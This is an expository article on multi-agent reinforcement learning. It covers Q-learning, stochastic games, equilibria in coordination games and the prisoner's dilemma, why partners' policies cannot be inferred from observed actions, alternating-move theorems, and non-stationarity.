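# Simultaneous action and agents' models of one another in multi-agent reinforcement learning

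## Learning agents, joint actions and shared payoffs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is a program that chooses actions and receives numerical rewards, which generally depend on the other agents' actions as well as its own. Warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated traders are standard examples. The field takes its learning methods from reinforcement learning and its definitions of a solution from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions.

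In most models in the field, all agents choose their actions at once. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026) point out in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* that an agent therefore cannot base its choice on what the others are choosing at that moment. It may see their actions afterwards, but it does not see their policies (the rules that assign a probability to each action in each situation) or the learning rules that change those policies. Much of the research is about how agents can learn and work together despite these limits.

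### One agent learning alone

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state s of the environment and picks an action a with probability π(a | s), where π is its policy. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with a probability that depends on s and a, and gives the agent a reward r. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

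The agent tries to maximize the expected value of its return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends after each step.

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the model with a Mars rover that must bring its samples back to base. A steep slope leads straight there, but the rover is as likely to fall and break (a reward of −10) as to arrive (10). A longer route passes two sites. Travelling to each site takes a day (−1), and the rover may get stuck in the rocks on the way (−3). With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the longer route has an expected return of about 4.1 and the slope 0. With γ = 0.5, the reward at the end of the longer route is discounted so much that the slope is better.

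The rover does not know these odds in advance and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, one of the basic methods for this, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each entry estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. After every step the agent corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose α is 0.1 and the slope's entry is 0. A safe arrival raises it to 1. A crash on the next attempt lowers it to 1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 1) = −0.1. Over many attempts, with α slowly shrinking, the entry settles at 0, the true average. For the detour, the γ term adds the discounted estimate for the rest of the journey to the reward for the first leg. Once the first site's value in the table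 is 6.2, a successful drive there produces a target of −1 + 0.95 × 6.2 = 4.89, although the rover has so far received only the −1.

An agent that always took the action with the highest estimated value might never discover a better one, so in practice it chooses at random a small fraction of the time. Q-learning provably finds an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate α shrinks suitably over time. The proof also assumes that the environment's rewards and transition probabilities stay fixed, but they don't when other agents are learning too.

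A policy-gradient method represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, and shifts them in the direction that raises the expected return.

### Several agents and one environment

The model for several agents is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and which computer scientists often call a Markov game. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares it with the single-agent model symbol by symbol and finds only two changes. A joint action, with one component per agent, replaces the single action, and a list of rewards replaces the single reward.

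1. All agents observe the state s.
2. Each agent i draws an action aᵢ from its own policy, without seeing what the others draw.
3. The joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and the state s together fix the probability T(s′ | s, a) of each possible next state.
4. Agent i receives the reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′), and the cycle repeats from s′.

No agent alone controls the state transition or its own reward. In level-based foraging, a test environment that Albrecht and colleagues use throughout their book, agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which two agents have to lift together. Each agent can move in four directions, collect, or do nothing, so three agents have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions. Each additional agent multiplies that number by six.

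Several simpler models are special cases of the stochastic game. A stochastic game with one agent is a Markov decision process. One with a single state is a repeated game, in which the agents face the same payoff table every round and their policies may depend on what everyone did in earlier rounds. If the agents play that table only once, the game is called a normal-form game.

What agents can gain from one another depends on how their rewards are related. In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one agent's gain is the other's loss, and in a general-sum game, the rewards can be related in any way. The designer determines the type of game by choosing the rewards. For example, foraging is a common-payoff game if every agent receives a reward of 1 whenever any agent collects an item, and a general-sum game if only the agents that lifted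 the item receive a reward.

A central planner can treat a common-payoff stochastic game as a single-agent problem with a very large set of actions, counting each joint action as one action, and run Q-learning on it. Because an optimal plan need not involve randomness, the agents can carry it out separately, each looking up the current state in its own copy and performing its own part.

This works only because all agents see the same state, which is not the case in a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The agents still share a common payoff, but after each joint action agent i receives a private observation oᵢ, with a probability Oᵢ(oᵢ | a, s′) that depends on the joint action and the new state. Its policy can use only its own observation history. Foraging takes this form when each agent sees just the squares around it. An agent that has spotted an item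 cannot assume that its partner knows the item exists, and the agents can no longer choose their actions by each following a copy of a plan written for the full state. Game theorists also arrived at this model, which they call a partially observable stochastic game with a common payoff. Garrido-Merchán points out that the two are mathematically the same.

### Best responses and equilibria in the matching game

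A very small game is enough to define what it means for agents to act well together. Two agents each choose A or B. Both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 if they do not.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 10 |

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) uses this game as its first test of how learners coordinate. The game has no conflict of interest and no hidden state, and the only thing an agent doesn't know is the other's choice.

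A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most, given the policies of the others. Suppose agent 2 plays A with probability q. Agent 1 then expects 10q from A and 10(1 − q) from B. Its only best response is A if q is above one half and B if q is below one half. If q is one half, both actions earn 5, and so does any mixture of them.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. In symbols, with Uᵢ for agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else, a joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if

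Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(π) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents may randomise. The matching game has three. If both agents play A, either one would drop from 10 to 0 by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, and the same goes for both playing B. These two are pure equilibria, meaning that neither agent randomises. In the mixed equilibrium each agent plays A with probability one half. If agent 1 plays A with probability p, the expected payoff to both is

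10 × [ pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) ]

and at p = q = ½ this comes to 5. Neither agent can improve on 5 by itself, because against an even mixture everything earns 5. The balance is delicate, though. If agent 2 leaned towards A even slightly, with q = 0.51, agent 1's best response would be to play A every time.

That formula multiplies the agents' probabilities because each agent draws its action independently. If both saw the same coin toss and played A on heads and B on tails, each would still play A half the time, but they would always match and earn 10. The mixed equilibrium loses half that payoff because independent draws match only half the time.

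Claus and Boutilier call an equilibrium optimal if no other equilibrium has greater value. In a common-payoff game the best joint action is always an equilibrium, since no agent can gain by leaving it. An optimal equilibrium is therefore one whose payoff no other joint action exceeds. Both pure equilibria of the matching game are optimal, but the mixed one is not. A pure equilibrium can also be suboptimal: if matching on B yielded 6 instead of 10, "both play B" would remain an equilibrium, because switching alone would still yield 0, but it would no longer be optimal. An agent that checks only whether it could gain by switching alone cannot tell whether an equilibrium is optimal.

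The original game is difficult because it has two optimal joint actions. A central planner picks either one and collects 10. Agents that choose separately may each play their part of an optimal joint action and still fail, if one is aiming for solution A and the other for solution B. Garrido-Merchán stresses that calculating the best achievable payoff gives the value 10 but does not determine which of the two solutions the agents will select.

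### The prisoner's dilemma

When payoffs differ between agents, an equilibrium can be bad for everyone. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Garrido-Merchán uses these payoffs, with agent 1's first:

| | Agent 2 plays C | Agent 2 plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 plays D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

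Other authors use different numbers (Albrecht and colleagues use losses) but rank the outcomes the same way. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is the best response either way, and the same holds for agent 2, so the only equilibrium of the one-shot game is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. A self-interested agent would defect even if it saw the other's choice in advance, whereas in the matching game seeing that choice would solve the problem.

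Repetition changes the dilemma because an agent's action can now affect what the other does later. If both agents know which round is the last, each does better by defecting in it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. If the game may always go on, the agents can sustain cooperation. A "grim trigger" policy, for example, cooperates until the other agent defects once and then defects forever. Against it, permanent cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting from the start earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is ½ or more.

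Tit-for-tat is more forgiving. It cooperates first and then copies the other agent's previous action, so it resumes cooperating once a defector cooperates. An opponent can exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With γ = 0.6, alternating gives a discounted return of 7.81, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation and 6.5 for steady defection. Steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat only when γ is at least ⅔.

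An agent's best response in a repeated game depends on its partner's whole policy, including what the partner would do in situations that have not yet arisen. With γ = 0.6, an agent does best to cooperate with grim trigger, to alternate between defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat, and to always defect against a partner that cooperates unconditionally. All three partners behave identically as long as the agent cooperates.

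### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Game theory often assumes that agents know the payoff table, but learning agents usually start without it and must estimate it while they play. Claus and Boutilier distinguished two ways of applying Q-learning to this problem, using terms that are still in use. An independent learner estimates the values of only its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint-action learner estimates the value of every joint action and keeps beliefs about the other agents' policies, so it must be able to observe their actions.

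In the matching game, which has only one state and ends after one step, the update rule shrinks to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]. An independent learner applies it to two entries, one for A and one for B. If its partner picks at random, both entries drift towards 5. A joint-action learner applies the rule to four entries, which approach 10, 0, 0 and 10. To choose, it still has to turn them into a value for each of its own actions, and it does so by weighting them with its beliefs:

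value of aᵢ = sum over a₋ᵢ of Q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Pr(a₋ᵢ)

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and Pr(a₋ᵢ) is the probability the agent assigns to them, which Claus and Boutilier took from the frequencies of past play. If the partner has played A and B equally often, the result is again 5 for each action, an early hint of why the extra information helps less than one might expect. Maisonhaute and colleagues found "joint-action learner" used elsewhere for a single controller that chooses every agent's action, which is the central planner described above.

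## What simultaneous choice hides, and what taking turns would reveal

Whether two agents choose simultaneously depends on what each knows about the other's choice, not on when they choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two competing firms planning marketing campaigns. One may commit months before the other, but if neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own, they are playing a simultaneous-move game. Chess is sequential because each player sees the last move before replying. If the players called out their moves while isolated from each other, they would be playing a different game. Similarly, two warehouse robots that select actions a few milliseconds apart choose simultaneously if the later robot doesn't know the earlier choice when it selects its own action.

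### Simultaneity as an information set

Game theorists formalize this idea with a game tree. Each node is a point where one agent acts, each branch is an action, and the payoffs are at the ends of the tree. An information set is a group of nodes that the acting agent cannot tell apart. The agent must have the same actions available at all of them, because different actions would reveal which node it had reached. Its policy uses the same probability distribution over actions at every node in the set.

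Only one agent acts at each node of a tree. Garrido-Merchán describes the standard way to represent simultaneous choice under this constraint, which is to put the agents in an arbitrary order and hide the earlier choices. If agent 1 chooses first in the matching game, agent 2 is then at one of two nodes, one reached by A and the other by B, and both are in a single information set. Reversing the order would give the same game.

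If each of agent 2's nodes had its own information set, agent 2 would see agent 1's choice before making its own, and the game would be sequential. Agent 2 has two deterministic policies in the simultaneous game, A and B, but would have four in the sequential game: always A, always B, copy agent 1, and do the opposite of agent 1. Copying earns 10 whatever agent 1 does, but it is not a possible policy in the simultaneous game.

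Garrido-Merchán uses a coin toss to show how much this information matters. An agent scores 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. If it sees the coin, it can always score 1, but if not, it averages one half whatever its policy, so it has nothing to learn. Agent 2 is in the same position when agent 1 plays A and B equally often. Its expected reward is 5 if it cannot see agent 1's choice and 10 if it can, and a better learning method cannot close that gap.

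Conversely, a designer can build turn-taking into a stochastic game by recording in the state whose turn it is and giving all the other agents only a "do nothing" action. Simultaneous choice is therefore part of the environment's design, and the designer can sometimes change it.

### The current action, the policy and the learning rule

An agent that chooses simultaneously lacks more information than just the other agent's current action. Suppose its partner in the matching game is an independent learner whose table holds 6 for A and 4 for B. Nine times in ten the partner takes the action with the higher entry, and otherwise it picks at random, so its policy plays A with probability 0.95. In this round, it picks at random and gets B.

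The agent does not know that its partner is about to play B. Afterwards it may see that the partner played B, but it does not see the 0.95 probability of A or the table that produced it. If the agent also played B, both receive 10, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the partner's entry for B rises from 4 to 4.6. The partner's policy stays the same because A still has the higher entry. Three more successes with B, with the entry for A unchanged, would raise B's entry to 6.06. The partner's probability of playing A would then drop from 0.95 to 0.05 in a single step, after several rounds without any change.

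The partner's action, policy and learning rule are thus three separate unknowns. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls the learning rule a "policy generating function", a map from an agent's history of observations to a policy. An observer that knew this map would still need the partner's history to work out the current policy, and the partner's observations and rewards may be private.

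The boundary between a policy and a learning rule depends partly on how we describe the agent because, as the survey notes, one could combine the two into a single map from histories to actions. Tit-for-tat responds to what the other agent did but never changes its policy, and one could also describe a Q-learner as following a single, very large fixed policy. Separating the policy from the learning rule is useful because the policy at a given moment may be simple enough to estimate. The combined map, by contrast, has a separate entry for every possible history, and no full history occurs twice in the same interaction.

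### What the agent sees afterwards

The survey distinguishes four levels of information. At the first, an agent sees only its own rewards, which is all Q-learning needs. At the second, it also sees the other agents' actions, which joint-action learners need. At the third, it sees their rewards as well, and at the fourth, it knows the complete reward function from the start. None of the levels includes the other agents' policies.

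An agent can sometimes deduce the joint action from its own reward. If it knows the table of the matching game and receives 10 for playing A, its partner must have played A too. An independent learner has no such table, so if it receives 10 for playing A in one round and 0 in the next, it can't tell whether its partner switched or the reward is simply random. Even an agent that knows the table can't always deduce the joint action. If three agents receive 10 only when all of them match, an agent that plays A and receives 0 can deduce that at least one of the others played B, but not which.

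Suppose the partner alternates, playing A, B, A, B. An independent learner that chooses at random finds that both of its actions average 5. An agent that sees the partner's actions could easily spot the pattern and use it to match the partner in every round. The joint-action learner of Claus and Boutilier would still miss the pattern, because it only counts how often the partner has played each action, and the counts are equal. Seeing the joint action helps only if the agent's model of its partner can use that information.

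Some algorithms can use an agent's own rewards alone to limit its regret, which is how much less it earned than it would have by always taking the single action that turned out best. These algorithms do not identify any agent's policy.

### Why a record of actions does not determine a policy

Now take the more favourable case, in which the agent sees every joint action. The argument that the policy stays hidden has three premises:

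1. Each observed action is one sample from the policy that produced it.
2. Situations that never arise yield no samples.
3. The policy may change between one sample and the next.

**One action is one sample from a policy.** Seeing a partner play A rules out only the policies that never play A. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to have a policy that picks A 50% of the time or one that picks A 60% of the time. Seeing A once raises the probability of the 60% policy from 0.5 to 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. Seeing B instead lowers it to about 0.44.

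How many observations would separate the two reliably? An agent might require that it mistake a 50% partner for a 60% one at most 5% of the time, and recognise a true 60% partner 80% of the time. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online statistics calculator, uses this formula for a one-sided test:

n = p₀(1 − p₀) × [ (z₁ + z₂ √(p(1 − p) / (p₀(1 − p₀)))) / (p − p₀) ]²

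Here p₀ is 0.5 and p is 0.6. The constants z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The result is 153 observations. The formula approximates the binomial distribution of the count of As with a normal distribution, as does NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook. The number of observations depends heavily on the gap. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 617, and telling 50% from 90% takes about eight.

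These numbers are for a single situation. In a two-agent, two-action game, a policy that depends on the previous joint action must be estimated in four situations, besides the opening move. If it depends on the last three joint actions, there are 64 situations, and observing each one 153 times takes nearly 10,000 observations.

An agent doesn't always need such a precise estimate. In the matching game, if its partner plays A 51% of the time and the agent estimates 49% and plays B, it loses only 0.2 per round. Sampling error causes large losses mainly when a small difference in the partner's policy requires a very different response.

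More data reduces sampling error but provides no samples of situations that never arise. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a million rounds of mutual cooperation will not distinguish an unconditional cooperator from a grim trigger, because the two differ only after a defection.

A mistaken belief of this kind can last forever. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) studies situations in which each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. The beliefs may be wrong about what would happen otherwise, but the players never observe anything that contradicts them. Suppose two agents both cooperate unconditionally, and each believes the other is playing grim trigger. With the payoffs used earlier and a discount factor γ of 0.9, each is playing a best response to its belief, so they cooperate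 forever. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could earn 5 per round by defecting against the other's actual policy, but in this case the agents do better because neither finds that out.

An agent could defect on purpose to find out whether its partner cooperates unconditionally. Suppose it defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the partner also cooperates in round 2, the agent takes it for an unconditional cooperator and defects from then on. If the partner defects in round 2, the agent cooperates again in round 3, then repeats the partner's round 3 action in every later round. Steady cooperation would have earned a discounted return of 30 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

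| Partner's policy | Partner's actions in rounds 1–3 | Agent's return | Gain or loss against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C | 48.2 | +18.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D, C | 29.3 | −0.7 |
| Grim trigger | C, D, D | 12.3 | −17.7 |

The agent loses little reward by running the test against tit-for-tat but a lot by running it against grim trigger, and it learns which one it faces only after it has defected. The agent's list of candidate policies may also be incomplete. The survey describes a policy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both agents took the same action in the previous round and defects if they took different ones. If Pavlov starts by cooperating, it takes the same actions as grim trigger through round 4 of this test. In round 5 it cooperates again, because both agents defected in round 4. For any finite record, some other policy would have produced the same actions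 so far but would act differently later.

Random exploration sometimes creates the missing situations, but slowly. If it leads to a given situation once in a hundred rounds, an agent needs about 15,000 rounds to observe its partner there 150 times. Some situations cannot recur. Once an agent has defected against a partner playing grim trigger, it can no longer observe how that partner treats an agent that has always cooperated.

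**The policy may change between samples.** The estimate of 153 observations assumes they all come from the same policy. The survey separates partners that don't adapt, partners whose policy changes by at most a small amount per step, and partners that may change abruptly. Even slow change can make the test unreliable. If the probability of A drifts by 0.001 per round, it moves by about 0.15 over 153 rounds, which is more than the difference of 0.1 the test was meant to detect. The agent can discard old observations, but then it has fewer left. If the partner can change abruptly, as the Q-learner above did, a long stable record doesn't guarantee that its policy will stay the same in the next round.

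A finite record of actions therefore cannot identify a partner's policy or learning rule unless the agent assumes something about which ones are possible. Collecting more data also affects the three obstacles differently. It reduces sampling error when the partner's policy is fixed, but it doesn't show what the partner would do in situations that never arise, and the data goes out of date when the partner learns.

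### What turn-taking adds

All this also holds for agents that take turns, because taking turns reveals the other agent's current action and nothing else about its policy. A chess player sees every move, but not how the opponent would have answered a different one. In an alternating prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would still look the same until someone defected.

For agents that want to coordinate, however, the current action may be all they need. Change the matching game so that the two ways of matching differ in value:

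| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 | 2 |

If the agents choose simultaneously, both playing B is still an equilibrium, though not an optimal one. If agent 1 instead chooses first while agent 2 watches, agent 2 will match whatever it sees. Agent 1 can work this out in advance and choose A. It still has to assume something about agent 2's policy, but assuming that agent 2 prefers 10 to 0 is far weaker than assuming how often it plays A.

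Economists have applied this reasoning to technology standards. *On Asynchronicity of Moves and Coordination* (Ambrus and Ishii, 2015) describes a 1985 result by Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner, who showed that firms all adopt a better standard if they decide publicly, one after another, but can get stuck with the old one if they decide simultaneously.

Revealing an action helps an agent only if the other agent will use the information in a way that benefits the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fugitive who must cross one of three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. If the pursuer saw which bridge the fugitive had chosen, the fugitive would lose.

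### Two theorems on alternating moves

In Farrell and Saloner's model, each firm decides once and for all. *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1996) studies agents that can keep revising their choices forever. Both agents choose an action at time 0. After that, agent 1 can change its action only in odd periods, and agent 2 only in even periods. In every period, both agents receive a payoff that depends on their two current actions.

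The theorems concern perfect equilibria, in which each agent's policy is a best response after every possible history, including histories that never occur. This excludes threats that an agent would not want to carry out. Returns here are multiplied by 1 − γ, so receiving 10 in every period is worth 10.

For common-payoff games, Lagunoff and Matsui proved two results:

- Once the best joint action is in place, the agents' return from then on equals the best payoff in every perfect equilibrium, whatever the discount factor.
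- If the agents are patient enough, every perfect equilibrium reaches the best joint action in a finite number of periods from any starting point, and its return is as close to the best payoff as one likes.

To see why the first theorem holds, let v be the lowest return that any perfect equilibrium gives when both agents have A in place. The agent whose turn it is can simply keep A. It then receives 10 in this period, and the next period begins with both agents again on A, so the rest is worth at least v. Therefore

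v ≥ (1 − γ) × 10 + γv

and rearranging gives v ≥ 10. No return can exceed 10, so v is exactly 10.

Another way to see this is that an agent would leave A only if it expected its partner to punish it for staying. In a common-payoff game, a punishment lowers the punisher's return exactly as much as its target's. The partner would therefore punish only under threat of something even worse, and that threat would need a worse one to back it up. With γ = 0.9, each threat in the chain has to lower the common return by at least 0.1 × (10 − 2) = 0.8. After thirteen threats the return would have to be below 0, the worst payoff in the table, so the chain cannot exist. This argument depends on discounting. If agents cared only about their long-run average payoff, Lagunoff and Matsui note, the steps could become arbitrarily small and the chain would never have to end.

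The second theorem builds on the first. Suppose both agents are playing B and it is agent 1's turn. If it switches to A, both receive 0 for one period. Agent 2 then sees A in place and switches too, because that secures 10 in every later period. Leaving B is therefore worth

(1 − γ) × 0 + γ × 10 = 10γ

Staying at B forever is worth 2, so leaving is better once γ exceeds 0.2. Waiting for the partner to leave first doesn't help. With γ = 0.5, leaving at once is worth 5, while waiting one turn for agent 2 to leave is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.5. The threshold depends on the payoff for a mismatch. If a mismatch gave both agents −10 instead of 0, leaving would be worth 20γ − 10 and would be better than staying only if γ exceeded 0.6.

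Lagunoff and Matsui extend both results to any finite number of agents and to random revision times, provided that no two agents can revise at the same moment. The results do not cover learning, however, because they assume that the agents know the payoff table, see every action and reason correctly about what follows. The theorems remove the need to know which equilibrium the partner is playing, since all equilibria lead to the best joint action when the agents are patient enough.

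### Why simultaneous repetition lacks this result

If the agents choose simultaneously in every period, playing B forever remains a perfect equilibrium, however patient they are. Suppose each agent's policy is to play B whatever has happened before. An agent that tries A gets 0 in that period, and its partner still plays B in the next, so the agent gains nothing by trying A.

In the alternating game, the first agent's A stays in place while the partner chooses, so the partner guarantees a match by switching to A. Under simultaneous choice, the A that the partner has just seen belongs to a finished round, and the partner has to guess whether the first agent will repeat it or go back to B when they both choose again. Lagunoff and Matsui attribute the difference to inertia, since an agent that cannot immediately change its action has committed itself to it for a while.

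A patient agent can imitate this commitment by repeatedly playing A until its partner switches to A too. If the partner switches after k rounds, this yields 10γᵏ, compared with 2 for staying at B. With γ = 0.9, persisting is better if the partner switches within 15 rounds. Whether the partner does so depends on its learning rule, which the agent cannot see. For teams with a shared payoff, a designer can also introduce an order during planning by working out one agent's actions at a time, then have all agents act simultaneously.

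### When the agents' interests differ

The first theorem relies on punishment hurting both agents equally. If their payoffs differ even slightly, a punisher may lose less than its target, and threats can become credible again. Lagunoff and Matsui connect this to a "folk theorem" that Prajit Dutta proved in 1995 for stochastic games. Folk theorems show that patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Under Dutta's theorem, sufficiently patient agents who alternate moves can approximate any feasible pair of payoffs in a perfect equilibrium, as long as each agent gets more than its partner could hold it to in the long run. Many of these outcomes are much worse for both agents than the best one.

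Dutta's theorem requires the feasible payoff pairs to fill an area when plotted on a plane. In a common-payoff game they all lie on one line, so the theorem does not apply. If one of the mismatches gave agent 1 a payoff of 0 and agent 2 a payoff of 1, the pairs would fill an area and the theorem would apply. For this reason, Ambrus and Ishii call the class of games covered by Lagunoff and Matsui's result nongeneric, meaning that almost any small change to the payoffs takes a game out of the class. They also report Lagunoff and Matsui's later reply that, for any fixed discount factor close to 1, there is a range of nearly common-payoff games in which every perfect equilibrium still comes close to the best outcome. The folk theorem applies when the payoffs are fixed first and the agents then become more and more patient.

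Agents of intermediate patience do better. Lagunoff and Matsui studied games in which all agents agree on the best joint action but may rank the others differently. If the best joint action gives both agents 10 and all other payoffs range from 0 to 2, Lagunoff and Matsui's conditions guarantee the best outcome for discount factors between 0.2 and about 0.55. Less patient agents may refuse to give up a payoff now for a better one later, and very patient ones can sustain elaborate punishments.

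Ambrus and Ishii obtained sharper conditions by considering only policies that depend on the actions currently in place. In their model, each agent can revise its action at random times. The outcome depends on k, the effective discount factor between now and the partner's next chance to revise. Very patient agents are certain to reach the better equilibrium if it is also risk-dominant. In a symmetric two-action game, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its action is the best response to a partner that picks each action with equal probability.

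When a mismatch gives both agents −10, the paper's condition implies that A is the only lasting outcome whenever k is above 0.6, which matches the threshold above. If instead only the agent playing A receives −10 and the other gets 0, then against an opponent equally likely to play A or B, A earns 0 on average and B earns 1, so B is risk-dominant. A is then the only lasting outcome exactly when k is between 0.6 and about 0.83. Above that range, the agents can get stuck at B, because each would expect the other to abandon A at the first opportunity and would rather leave first than be left with the −10.

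A deadline can remove this problem. *Asynchronicity and Coordination in Common and Opposing Interest Games* (Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues, 2013) studies agents that prepare their actions in advance and can revise them at random times. Only the actions in place at the deadline count. If two agents agree on the best joint action and the preparation phase is long enough, they almost certainly end up choosing it, even if it is risk-dominated. Shortly before the deadline, neither agent would leave the best joint action, because it might not get another chance to return. The reasoning then works backwards from that point, and the deadline rules out an endless series of punishments that could interfere. With three or more agents, the result requires their payoffs to be sufficiently similar.

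If the agents prefer different equilibria, asynchronous revision usually still leads to a single outcome, but that outcome favors one of them. Suppose one equilibrium gives the agents 2 and 1, the other gives them 1 and 2, and a mismatch gives both 0. Calcagno and colleagues found that the agent with fewer chances to revise gets the equilibrium it prefers. Being slower commits that agent to its choice, so the faster agent adapts.

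These results require agents to see each other's prepared actions and to revise their own at separate times. If agents cannot see what the other has prepared, the preparation phase changes nothing and the equilibria are those of the one-shot game. Occasional separate revisions are not enough, because Calcagno and colleagues proved that if the agents nearly always revise at the same moment, every equilibrium in which each agent would strictly lose by switching alone can survive until the deadline. In an ordinary stochastic game, all agents choose afresh at every step, so they have no separate revisions.

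## Why other learners make an agent's environment non-stationary

The other agents in an independent learner's environment are learning too, so the environment changes while the agent is still learning about it. The agent's actions start to lead to different rewards or next states than before. Researchers call this change non-stationarity.

### The decision problem that one agent faces

Suppose that all agents see the state s, and that every agent except agent i follows a fixed policy that depends only on s. When agent i takes action aᵢ, the others produce the joint action a₋ᵢ with probability π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s), the product of their separate probabilities. Averaging the game's transitions and rewards over everything the others might do gives

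Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

rᵢ(s, aᵢ) = sum over a₋ᵢ and s′ of π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) × T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Rᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, s′)

The left-hand sides depend only on the state and on agent i's own action. Agent i therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which it can solve with single-agent Q-learning without knowing that other agents exist.

For example, two foraging agents stand next to an item that takes both of them to lift. If agent 2 tries to collect it 30% of the time, agent 1's "collect" action succeeds with probability 0.3. To agent 1, this looks exactly like an item that it can lift alone with a 30% chance of success. If agent 2 later learns to collect 80% of the time, the item seems to have become easier to lift, although it hasn't changed.

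Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the corresponding equation for the agent's action values and identified π₋ᵢ as the term that changes during training. The game's T and R stay fixed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the environment an agent faces its "perspective environment" and notes that the agent's expected return can change even if the game and the agent's own policy do not.

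The derivation needs a small change if the other agents have memory. Against tit-for-tat, for example, the state must include the agent's own previous action. If the others act on private observations, part of the state is hidden from the agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an independent learner's problem as one whose states include the other agents' unobserved histories.

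### Which premise of the convergence proof fails

The convergence theorem in *Q-learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) requires endless exploration and bounded rewards. For each action in each state, the learning rates must also sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number. A rate of 1/k at the k-th visit meets this condition.

An agent surrounded by other learners can meet all of these conditions. In the matching game, its rewards stay between 0 and 10, it can keep exploring forever, and it sets its own learning rate. But the conditions also rest on the assumption that every sample comes from the same Markov decision process. That assumption fails here, so there is no single set of correct values for the estimates to converge to.

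Suppose the agent's partner in the matching game plays A half the time, and the agent has correctly learned that A is worth 5. The partner then starts playing A 90% of the time, so the true value of A jumps to 9 (and that of B drops to 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap on average, so after n updates the expected gap is

4 × 0.9ⁿ

The expected estimate is 5.4 after one update, 7.6 after ten and 8.5 after twenty, when it first comes within 0.5 of the true value. The agent updates the estimate only when it plays A, so twenty updates may take many more than twenty rounds.

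A learning rate of 0.5 would need only three updates, but it would make the estimate noisier because each reward is either 0 or 10. Once the partner has settled at 90%, the estimate fluctuates around 9 with a standard deviation of about 1.7, compared with 0.7 for a learning rate of 0.1.

The shrinking learning rate that the theorem requires does much worse here. With a rate of 1/k, the estimate is the average of all rewards so far, so it adjusts to a change more slowly the longer the agent has been learning. If the agent had played A 100 times before the partner changed, it would have to play A another 700 times to come within 0.5 of the new value.

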